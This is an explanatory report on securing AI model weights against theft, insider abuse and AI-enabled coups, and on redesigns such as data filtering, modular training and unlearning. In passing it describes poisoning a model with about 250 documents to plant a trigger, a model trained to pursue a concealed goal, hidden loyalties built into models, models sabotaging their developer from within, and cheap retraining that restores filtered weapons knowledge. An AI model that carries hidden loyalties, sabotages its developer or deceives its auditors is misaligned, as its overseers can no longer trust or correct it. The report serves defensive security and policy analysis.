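"SL2+" is Google's own addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures to SL2, such as background checks and a security team on call day and night, to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. Google uses RAND's levels to describe the attackers it wants to stop, but does not promise to adopt RAND's lists of measures.

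The companies' recommendations are closest on weapons that already exist and on fully automated research. For the weapons, both recommend fairly modest security. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. This assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person, but a capable thief could publish the weights or sell them to people who could never have stolen them. Google says that a leak of such a model could be "highly damaging". Its recommendation is therefore more convincing if the thief is a state that keeps the weights secret than if the thief wants to embarrass the company by publishing them.

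For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-funded states might want the model but still recommends only SL2+. It argues that defenders could use AI to protect themselves and society could adapt, so the cost of stronger security is hard to justify. This argument depends on defenders fixing their systems before the thief attacks them. Unlike a biological weapon, a software flaw can often be fixed with an update, but many organisations install updates late. RAND cites criminals who, from 2015 to 2018, attacked systems using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

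Google recommends SL4 for a model that can automate AI research because a thief with enough computing power could use it to develop far more powerful models quickly. It recommends SL3 for a model that only accelerates research. It expects much of that acceleration to come from how a company combines several models with its own working methods, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights.

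Neither Anthropic nor Google unconditionally promises to reach SL4. Anthropic separates its recommendations for the industry from its own plans. For new chemical and biological weapons, it plans to extend protections "at least as strong as" its current ones to more uses of its models. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical development work. Google says that its recommended levels will only be effective if every leading developer adopts them, and it may accept weaker security when comparable public models already have less. This argument is based on marginal risk, so it doesn't justify weaker security for the developer of the most capable model.

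### How well developers protect weights today

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, estimates that security at leading AI companies is broadly at SL3, which would be enough against criminal groups but not against states. Companies do not publish the details needed to check this outside estimate.

That may be generous. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although she expects companies to move them into data centres. RAND's SL2 list already requires developers to keep weights exclusively on servers, so a company that allows this would fall short of SL2 on a basic requirement.

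Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, is also narrower than RAND's SL3 in at least one respect. SL3 covers insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk from models at that level of capability.

If the SL3 estimate is right, companies are one level below what Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models. Reaching the recommended level means defending against a much stronger attacker, with a team of 100 people instead of ten, a budget of $10 million instead of $1 million, and state powers such as the ability to intercept communications. RAND also says that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If five such operations targeted one developer in a year, each with an independent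 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 41 percent.

Data centres are another weakness. IAPS says they are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and expects companies to build many of them outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. Official guidance is still at an early stage. In July 2026, NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which covers threats, security gaps and basic recommendations.

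The gap means a developer may have to delay a model before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it will be. Suppose reaching SL4 takes three years and training the next model takes six months. A developer that expects the model to need SL4 but has not begun the security work would have to delay training by two and a half years to have the protection in place when training ends. Checkpoints saved late in training would still be exposed, and they may be almost as capable as the finished model. Starting the security work early is a much smaller burden than a delay of that length, and the developer can still decide not to train the model.

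### Known thefts and intrusions

Only some of the publicly known cases involve weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders permanently obtained the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites press reports that a Meta language model leaked online in March 2023 and that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted release. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor, and did so on the day the limited release began. The group did not need the weights. The case is a warning about restricted release, because each partner with access gives intruders another possible route to the model.

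Other intruders took information about how a company's technology works. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. RAND describes older attacks on companies that now develop leading models. Hackers obtained trade secrets from Google in an operation known as Aurora, and a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. Both companies had invested heavily in security. Stolen code or plans may help a rival build its own model but do not give it a finished one.

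Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the replies, which is called distillation. RAND lists this among its 38 ways to obtain or imitate a model's weights, but its experts were very uncertain about how well such methods work. One defence is to limit how many requests each account can make.

Distillation affects the decision differently from theft because the copier needs access to the running model. Withholding release therefore largely prevents it, and filters help by limiting which answers the copier can collect. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying that they had not reached dangerous thresholds but that distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

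None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a state, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a leading model's weights would also have a strong reason to keep the theft secret, since the developer would improve its security if it found out.

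### Does theft matter less than it seems?

The three main arguments that developers worry too much about theft are that the thief needs computers to run the model, that the stolen model soon loses its advantage, and that misusing the product may be easier than stealing the weights. Each is convincing when applied to some attackers but not others.

| Attacker | Needs computing power | Stolen model loses its advantage | Product is easier to misuse |
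|---|---|---|---|
| Person acting alone | A real obstacle, unless someone else hosts the model | Often true, if the person can wait | Usually true |
| Criminal group | A modest cost, since it can rent computers | Often true, except for urgent or time-limited attacks | Usually true, while the product can be jailbroken cheaply |
| Leading state | Hardly an obstacle | Weak, if even a few months' lead is valuable | Weak, because the state wants unrestricted and secret use |

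A model with terabytes of weights does not run on an ordinary home computer, which rules out many amateurs. But how much computing power a thief needs depends on the purpose. A person who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few thousand answers, and a criminal group can rent the machines to produce them. Running thousands of copies to automate AI research takes far more computing power, so only states and large companies could do it. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop these same attackers. If a thief publishes the weights, others can use the model as soon as one person with suitable computers offers access to it.

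The second argument depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the leading models. On that estimate, a criminal who steals a new model gains roughly four months over someone who waits for a comparable open-weight model. The Carnegie Endowment's hypothetical weapon-maker has six months for the whole project, so the theft would bring the attack forward, but the attack might have been possible without it.

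The four-month gap is an average for general ability, though, and it may be longer for a specific dangerous skill, especially if the makers of open-weight models remove the relevant training data. A thief who takes an unreleased model also gains the time that would have passed before its release. Four months may matter to a state that wants to use the model to build better ones, and society would lose those months to prepare.

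If open-weight models catch up that fast, the developer's security can only delay the danger. That weakens the case for spending years on SL4 to protect one model. It is a weaker objection to building SL4 facilities, because the developer can reuse them to protect each new model during the months when it is ahead.

Anthropic has used the third argument to set its security standard. In the May 2025 change, it reasoned that the danger from weapons that already exist comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. For ordinary criminals, the costs support that view. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than $14,000 for the best-protected models. SL3 is meant to stop attacks with budgets of up to $1 million, about 70 times that amount.

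Theft will become more attractive by comparison as product safeguards improve. The argument also fails entirely for a model the developer has kept from the public because its deployment safeguards were too weak. Criminals cannot misuse such a model as customers, so they have to steal it or find someone with access.

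## How does the risk of abuse by insiders change the decision?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public usually keeps using it internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it.

The risk of insider abuse depends partly on how many people have access to such a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting serious abuse in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 1 percent with 1,000 people, as in the earlier example, and about 0.05 percent with 50. The developer can therefore lower the risk from a rare malicious employee by giving fewer people access. But senior staff will usually keep their access, and some of the worst abuses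 require someone senior.

### Four kinds of abuse

An insider can steal the weights, use a less protected internal version to cause harm, or secretly alter the model. The company's leaders could also use the model to seize power. The safeguards against these abuses overlap only partly, and different people could switch off each one.

| Abuse | Safeguards that help | Who could switch them off |
|---|---|---|
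| Stealing the weights | Two-person approval for access, tools that let staff run the model without copying it, limits on outgoing data | Administrators and security engineers, especially if two of them cooperate |
| Using an unguarded internal version for harm | The filters that customers face, logs of every request, a short list of people who may work without filters | Engineers who run the internal service, and managers who grant exemptions |
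| Secretly altering a model | A second person's review of code and training data, records that nobody can edit, independent audits of the finished model | Senior researchers who approve changes, and whoever controls the records |
| Leaders seizing power | Usage rules that bind executives, records that outsiders can inspect, access for several independent groups | The leaders themselves, unless outsiders hold some of the controls |

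If the developer cannot stop employees from copying the weights, it has the same options as with outside thieves, including deleting the model. If employees could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack, the developer can restrict internal deployment and continue training. If employees could secretly alter the model, releasing it is dangerous because customers and governments could end up relying on a model that serves someone else's interests. The developer should then hold the release until auditors have examined the model. None of these measures works against leaders who can overrule them.

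Someone can plant a hidden behavior in a model with very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger phrase in models of different sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, though, which is probably much easier to teach than lasting loyalty to one person.

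Auditors have some chance of finding such changes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. A useful audit may therefore require access that the developer would rather not give, because any auditor who can see the weights could steal them.

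### What insiders have done so far

In the best-documented court case, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, according to the US Department of Justice. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

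Ding's methods were simple. Prosecutors said he copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

Two other companies have taken former staff to court. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code to disrupt the training of its models. Of the three cases, ByteDance's is the closest to secretly altering a model, but the intern's alleged aim was to disrupt training, which people notice sooner than a hidden loyalty in a model.

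Both leaks of model weights that RAND counts seem to have started with people who had permission to use them. Meta had given its language model to approved researchers before the model appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer that had early access.

Court records probably understate insider abuse. Copying files leaves traces and gives the company grounds to sue, but an employee who asks an internal model for help with a weapon takes nothing, and the only evidence may be a log that nobody reads.

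### The gap in NIST's halt rule

The halt rule in NIST's 2025 draft applies only to unauthorised access. In a footnote, NIST explains that this generally means a break-in by someone with no permission to use the system. It distinguishes this from unauthorised use, such as jailbreaking a model or violating the terms of service, in which someone abuses access that the developer legitimately gave them.

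The halt rule applies when an employee with no permission to reach the weights breaks into the storage system, because that is unauthorised access. The rule is less clear for an employee who works with the weights every day and copies them to a drive. Under the footnote this looks like unauthorised use, but NIST's glossary also counts it as unauthorised access when someone obtains, without permission, information that helps recreate a model. NIST also tells developers to consider malicious insiders when they estimate the risk of unauthorised access, so it probably meant the rule to include this employee. A company that wanted to continue could still read the rule as excluding them.

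The third employee asks an internal version of the model that has no safeguards how to make a weapon. This is plainly unauthorised use, and the halt rule does not apply, no matter how many employees could do the same. The rule also does not clearly apply to a researcher who alters a model during a training run he has permission to manage, or to a chief executive who orders staff to remove the filters.

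NIST's appendix of example safeguards partly fills the gap. It says that significant changes to the development plan, possibly including a delay, may be appropriate if the available safeguards cannot protect a model from misuse, including "internal abuse". For models with sufficiently severe risks, it suggests logging employees' conversations with the model, limiting access to some employees, requiring several employees to use the model together, and keeping the model's other safeguards on for staff. But unlike the halt rule, the appendix does not name an event that should lead to a delay. NIST could close most of the gap by including an increase in the risk of internal misuse among the events that call for a halt.

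The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, supported NIST's advice on insiders in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). It also wanted NIST to treat AI models themselves as possible insider threats, since they increasingly act on their own with access to company systems.

### Anthropic's changing standard for insiders

Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Its ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its policy extended the exclusion to every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered other employees. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its updates page.

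Anthropic argued that a jailbreak is likelier than a theft. It also said that, for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the danger came mainly from a model sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

Critics doubted that the change was minor. The definition depends on what a person can request, so it could include much of the technical staff, though outsiders did not know how much. The standard also still had to stop organised criminals, who often take over employees' accounts. A company that is not protected against an employee with access to the weights may not be protected against a hacker using that employee's password.

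They also rejected the reasoning about research. A less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work, so theft would matter even if sabotage was the greater danger. The timing also made some critics suspect that Anthropic had failed to meet the old standard. That is possible, but the company may have met it with temporary protections that were too burdensome to keep.

The definition also raised a question about cloud companies, because some of their staff can physically reach the machines that process the weights. Defenders of the change said that Anthropic meant people with permission to use the weights, and that good cloud systems keep even senior operators out of customers' data. Critics replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have often bypassed such protections. The SL5 draft's warning about physical attacks supports the critics on this point.

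The immediate danger was probably limited. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* described the higher standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, since the company was not sure the model needed it. The critics have a stronger case about later models, because the same standard would have applied until a model reached Anthropic's next capability threshold.

In its July 2026 policy, version 3.4, Anthropic recommends a far stricter standard for models that can automate AI research. A developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, and controls or monitoring that stop people from getting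 around it, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.

As with SL4, Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise it unilaterally. It plans to use AI to search its own development logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, as part of what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would also look for training that departs from the public document describing how its models should behave. Such logs could expose a secret alteration but not prevent it, and they would be of little use against a chief executive who could decide what happens to the findings.

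### How well insider controls work

Two-person approval is probably the most valuable control against theft. Anthropic described a version in non-binding plans in October 2024, under which no employee would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed it would give a reason, get a colleague's approval, confirm the request on a physical device and receive only temporary permission.

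Requiring a second person's approval reduces insider risk less than it would if people turned malicious independently. The 50 people in the earlier example form 1,225 possible pairs, and if they acted independently, the chance that both members of at least one pair would turn malicious in a year would be about 1 in 8 million. But accomplices are not independent, because one may recruit, pressure or deceive the other. An approver who signs 40 requests a day may also stop reading them.

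People can bypass a review if the system lets them. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI said that somebody had changed the model's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed its code review. The change was crude, and users noticed it within hours.

Intelligence agencies have long experience with the same controls. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the US National Security Agency, copied large numbers of secret documents and leaked them in 2013. The agency responded by requiring two people for sensitive administrative work, and it planned to cut its system administrators by about 90 percent. But Harold Martin, another contractor, kept taking secret material home until his arrest in 2016. The new controls may have stopped other people, but such successes rarely become public,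 so the record makes controls look worse than they are.

Limiting access and separating teams reduce what any one person can take. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that do not expose the weights, and separate compartments for different kinds of secrets. Separation also means fewer colleagues can notice wrongdoing. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Citing the sensitivity of some information, it promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees. The change protects secrets, but fewer employees can now compare the full report with what the company tells the public.

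Logging works only if it covers the people and systems that matter. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed monitoring of proposed code changes and automated checks on employees' use of its coding tool. A security blog's review of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that this after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. In one incident, Anthropic could not confirm a conclusion because it had no monitoring record.

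Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls may do little to stop an employee who bypasses them on purpose.

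Contractors have already used an internal version of a model without the usual filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. This may be the intrusion through a contractor described earlier. Nobody took the model's weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip, and its own monitoring had apparently missed weeks of misuse.

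A company also has to act on suspicious behavior it notices. Air Force investigators found that supervisors of Jack Teixeira, who posted secret US documents online in 2022 and 2023, had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but had not reported everything they saw. Written usage rules help by defining what reviewers should treat as a violation. Without them, an employee who asks an internal model about viruses can say he was testing it.

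Vetting removes some dangerous people before they get access, but experience in other fields gives little reason to rely on it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan (2014) warned nuclear facilities against assuming that background checks would solve the problem. They reported that insiders had committed or assisted every theft of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances were public. People can also become a threat after they pass a check, for example through debt, a grievance or threats against relatives.

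These controls take up researchers' time and reduce staff privacy. Strict vetting could exclude people because of their nationality or family, in a field that recruits worldwide. Heavy monitoring may also discourage honest employees from reporting that the company is breaking its own rules. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation, but this helps only if staff believe monitoring will not identify them.

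A developer can reduce these burdens by applying the strictest controls to a small number of dangerous models. If it cannot monitor everyone who uses a version without filters, it should give that version to fewer people and let the rest use a filtered one. This is much less disruptive than pausing training, and the developer can do it the day it finds the gap in monitoring.

### When the insider runs the company

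*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Coups today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. AI systems could remove that protection if they can do the same work and obey whoever controls them.

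"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Heads of state or military leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that armies and governments later adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use those systems to gain power until they could take over.

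The argument depends on AI outperforming people at most of this work, and on governments giving it control of important systems. No company leader could take over a country with a chatbot. But someone could give a model a hidden loyalty much earlier, because companies use their models to help build the next ones, and the alteration might carry over.

Competition also makes a coup harder, because exclusive access to a model gives little power if several rivals have equally good ones. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best published ones, which suggests that leads are short. But a coup would use the best internal model, which the estimate doesn't cover, and a company that automates its research might widen its lead quickly. Employees could warn the public or refuse to help, but the leaders would need fewer of them if research were automated.

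Nobody can give a reliable probability for such a coup, but it is still worth defending against because many of the measures, such as logs, audits and two-person approval, also work against ordinary theft and misuse. The case for halting all training because of this risk is much weaker today. It becomes stronger if a model can automate research and its developer's leaders can still remove every safeguard by themselves.

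Secrecy makes insider abuse harder to detect. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that companies may keep their most capable systems in-house and use them to speed up research. Power could then build up inside a company without the public or the government noticing. They recommend that companies set internal usage policies, oversee who may use a system and for what, and disclose some of this to governments.

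Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 fits part of that prediction, but Anthropic told the public about it in a risk report. The company's current policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from automated research or from the model's own harmful behaviour. The policy would not require this analysis for an internal model that was more dangerous only because employees could use it to make weapons.

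Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, so that no one has exclusive access. This conflicts with the usual response to misuse, which is to withhold the model. Withholding it protects the public from malicious customers but gives the developer's own leaders exclusive access. The developer could instead give access to a few independent groups, such as government evaluators and outside researchers, while keeping the weights on its own secure machines. Each additional group gives intruders another way in, as the Mythos cases showed, so sharing access only makes sense if the developer can monitor every group.

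## What can be redesigned instead of stopping?

Security and insider controls are meant to keep the wrong people away from a model, but they don't make the model less dangerous. A developer can also change the model itself so that less harm follows when those controls fail.

A redesign survives a theft only if it changes the weights themselves. The table compares the main options against the three routes to misuse.

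| Redesign | Misuse by customers | Theft of the weights | Abuse by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Helps, unless the user supplies the material | Helps until the thief retrains the model | Helps against staff who can only send requests |
| Remove knowledge after training | Helps | Barely helps, because brief retraining restores it | Helps against staff who can only send requests |
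| Make the weights harder to retrain | Adds little | Raises the thief's costs | Raises costs for staff who can retrain the model |
| Keep dangerous skills in a separate model or module | Helps | Helps if the thief gets only the general model | Helps against staff without access to the separate part |
| Train a smaller model first | Limits the harm until the larger model exists | Same | Same |
| Give access only to vetted users | Helps | No protection | No protection, unless the limits also apply to staff |
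| Add filters, monitoring and account checks | Helps | No protection | Helps only if the developer applies them internally |

None of these options prevents an insider from planting a hidden loyalty in a model, or a company's leaders from using the model to seize power. Both abuses can rely on abilities that nobody would want to remove.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering means finding dangerous documents before pretraining and leaving them out. In one of the largest public tests, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. One version sent documents with two or more of these terms to a classifier, a small program that checked whether the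 text really concerned dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped all of these documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on questions from a public test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored no better than chance in the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge or common sense.

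Anthropic got a weaker result when it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the accuracy above guessing. Useful abilities did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the accuracy of a model that knows the field well.

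Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second classifier, which had scored best on artificial test documents. The resulting model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained without filtering. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

Filtering training data more finely can remove more of the dangerous knowledge while doing less damage elsewhere. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any ability with weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

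Rathi and Radford found that removing knowledge with their finer filter made a model better at recognising what it should refuse. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests.

In these experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

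### How easily a thief can restore the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology papers. They adjusted the weights up to 10,000 times, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred adjustments. They presented the result as strong resistance to tampering.

The low price of the same attack is less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that one retraining run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. They concluded that an attacker with a suitable collection of papers and the skill to retrain a model could reverse the filter for less than $100.

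Their own experiment used protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text and can help design new proteins. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger versions clearly worse at predictions about mutations in viral proteins but had almost no effect on predictions for other proteins. Retraining even the largest model on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, so anyone with the missing protein sequences and some technical skill could retrain them without stealing anything.

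The cost rises with the size of the model, but probably not enough to matter to a capable thief. The computing power needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If 305 million tokens were also enough for a model 100 times larger than O'Brien's, the run would cost about $5,000. The criminal syndicates RAND describes have up to $1 million for a single operation.

Filtering therefore protects better against people who receive a stolen model than against those who steal it. Someone who downloads a leaked copy may have neither the papers nor the skill to retrain it. That protection ends once one skilled person publishes a version with the filtered knowledge restored.

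The developer can make retraining harder by controlling the documents it filtered out of the training data. A good filter collects the most dangerous documents in one place, and these are what an attacker needs to retrain the model. The developer should delete them or guard them as closely as the weights. An employee who can read them and also retrain the model faces hardly any obstacle to restoring the knowledge that the filter kept out.

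Removing knowledge after training, called unlearning, is much weaker. The developer further trains the finished model to scramble its internal response to dangerous text while preserving its response to everything else. This costs far less than training a new model. However, circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a thief who retrained a stolen model could remove the protection by accident.

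Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining lasts longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

| Method, in a model with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to undo it |
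|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens (about 75,000 words) |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing them during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens (about 1.6 million words) |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, compared with 3 in the smallest model tested, which had 113 million weights. The advantage might keep growing in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is still about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, and the attack succeeded against every method.

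Filtering looks far more fragile here than in O'Brien's tests, partly because the measures differ. A model may learn to predict medical text largely by picking up its vocabulary and style, but O'Brien's questions required particular facts. Neither measure shows how much retraining a thief would need before the model could guide someone through making a weapon.

### Keeping dangerous skills apart

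Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as from terrorists. To avoid this, a developer can train a general model on filtered data, then train a copy further on the dangerous field and give only trusted users access to the copy. The copy needs the strongest security, but only once its extra training begins. A developer without SL4 protection for its main data centres might be able to provide it at one smaller site.

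Training a full model for every combination of skills would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) got several combinations from one training run by attaching small modules to a shared core, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Virology text always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the core only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. Switching the module off then removed most of that knowledge from the model's answers.

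In a model with 800 million weights, this worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, with a fifth of the computing power. It also coped better than filtering with missing labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, a model with its module switched off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data matched one 85 percent of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) pursues the same aim by confining knowledge of biology from Wikipedia to designated weights, and reports a better trade-off than filtering, though with some extra computing power.

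Switching a module off gives no protection if a thief steals it along with the core, so the developer has to store the modules elsewhere. Even then, a module's small size makes it quicker to steal than a whole model. Each module in the 800-million-weight model was about 6 percent of the model's size. A thief who already had the core of a one-terabyte model would need only the module, which at that proportion would take about a week to leak through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second. The whole model would take 116 days.

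The evidence for modules is also limited. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion weights, and their simulated attacker retrained the models on only about half a million tokens. They expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

Some designs leave dangerous knowledge in the model and restrict only the permission to use it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model uses this knowledge only after a special marker, which the company's server inserts. A customer who types the marker gets a refusal. This may work well for a hosted product, but a thief who runs the model on their own server can insert the marker, so theft defeats this design just as it defeats filters and account checks.

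### Training a smaller model first

A developer can test a filter or a module on a smaller model before paying for the full one.

However, small models can give misleading results. Rathi and Radford's smaller models scored so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that their scores could not show whether the filter had worked. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, filtering clearly worsened predictions about viral mutations only in the two largest sizes. A developer that had tested only the smaller ones would have concluded that the filter had not affected that skill.

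The more dangerous mistake is to assume that a large model will lack an ability because a small one lacks it. A developer can forecast better by training models of several sizes and following the trend, and it can then stop at the largest size it can protect. The forecast may still miss an ability that appears only at the next size.

### Outside material and skills with two uses

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but an attacker who both retrained a model and supplied the passages beat every combination of defences.

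O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model adds little danger, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the model might choose the relevant passages, connect them and explain what went wrong. In AISI's virus study, people with only the internet did much worse than those who also had a model. The models were not filtered, so the study doesn't show how much of the help came from stored knowledge.

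A company that hosts its model can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Stolen weights would then lack the material, although the database would also need protection.

Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders need the same skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which its GPT-6 Astra model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while attacking V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers so they can fix them, which would not have been possible with a model that couldn't find the flaws.

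The ability to break into software also doesn't come from a small set of documents that could be removed. Much of it comes from understanding code, which many customers pay for. Roland and colleagues did isolate cybersecurity in a module, but they trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could carry out attacks. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

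### Restricting access to the dangerous skills

To limit hacking misuse, developers have therefore mostly restricted who can use a model instead of removing its hacking abilities. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, but outsiders reportedly reached it through a contractor. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so anyone who stole the weights of one would also have the other.

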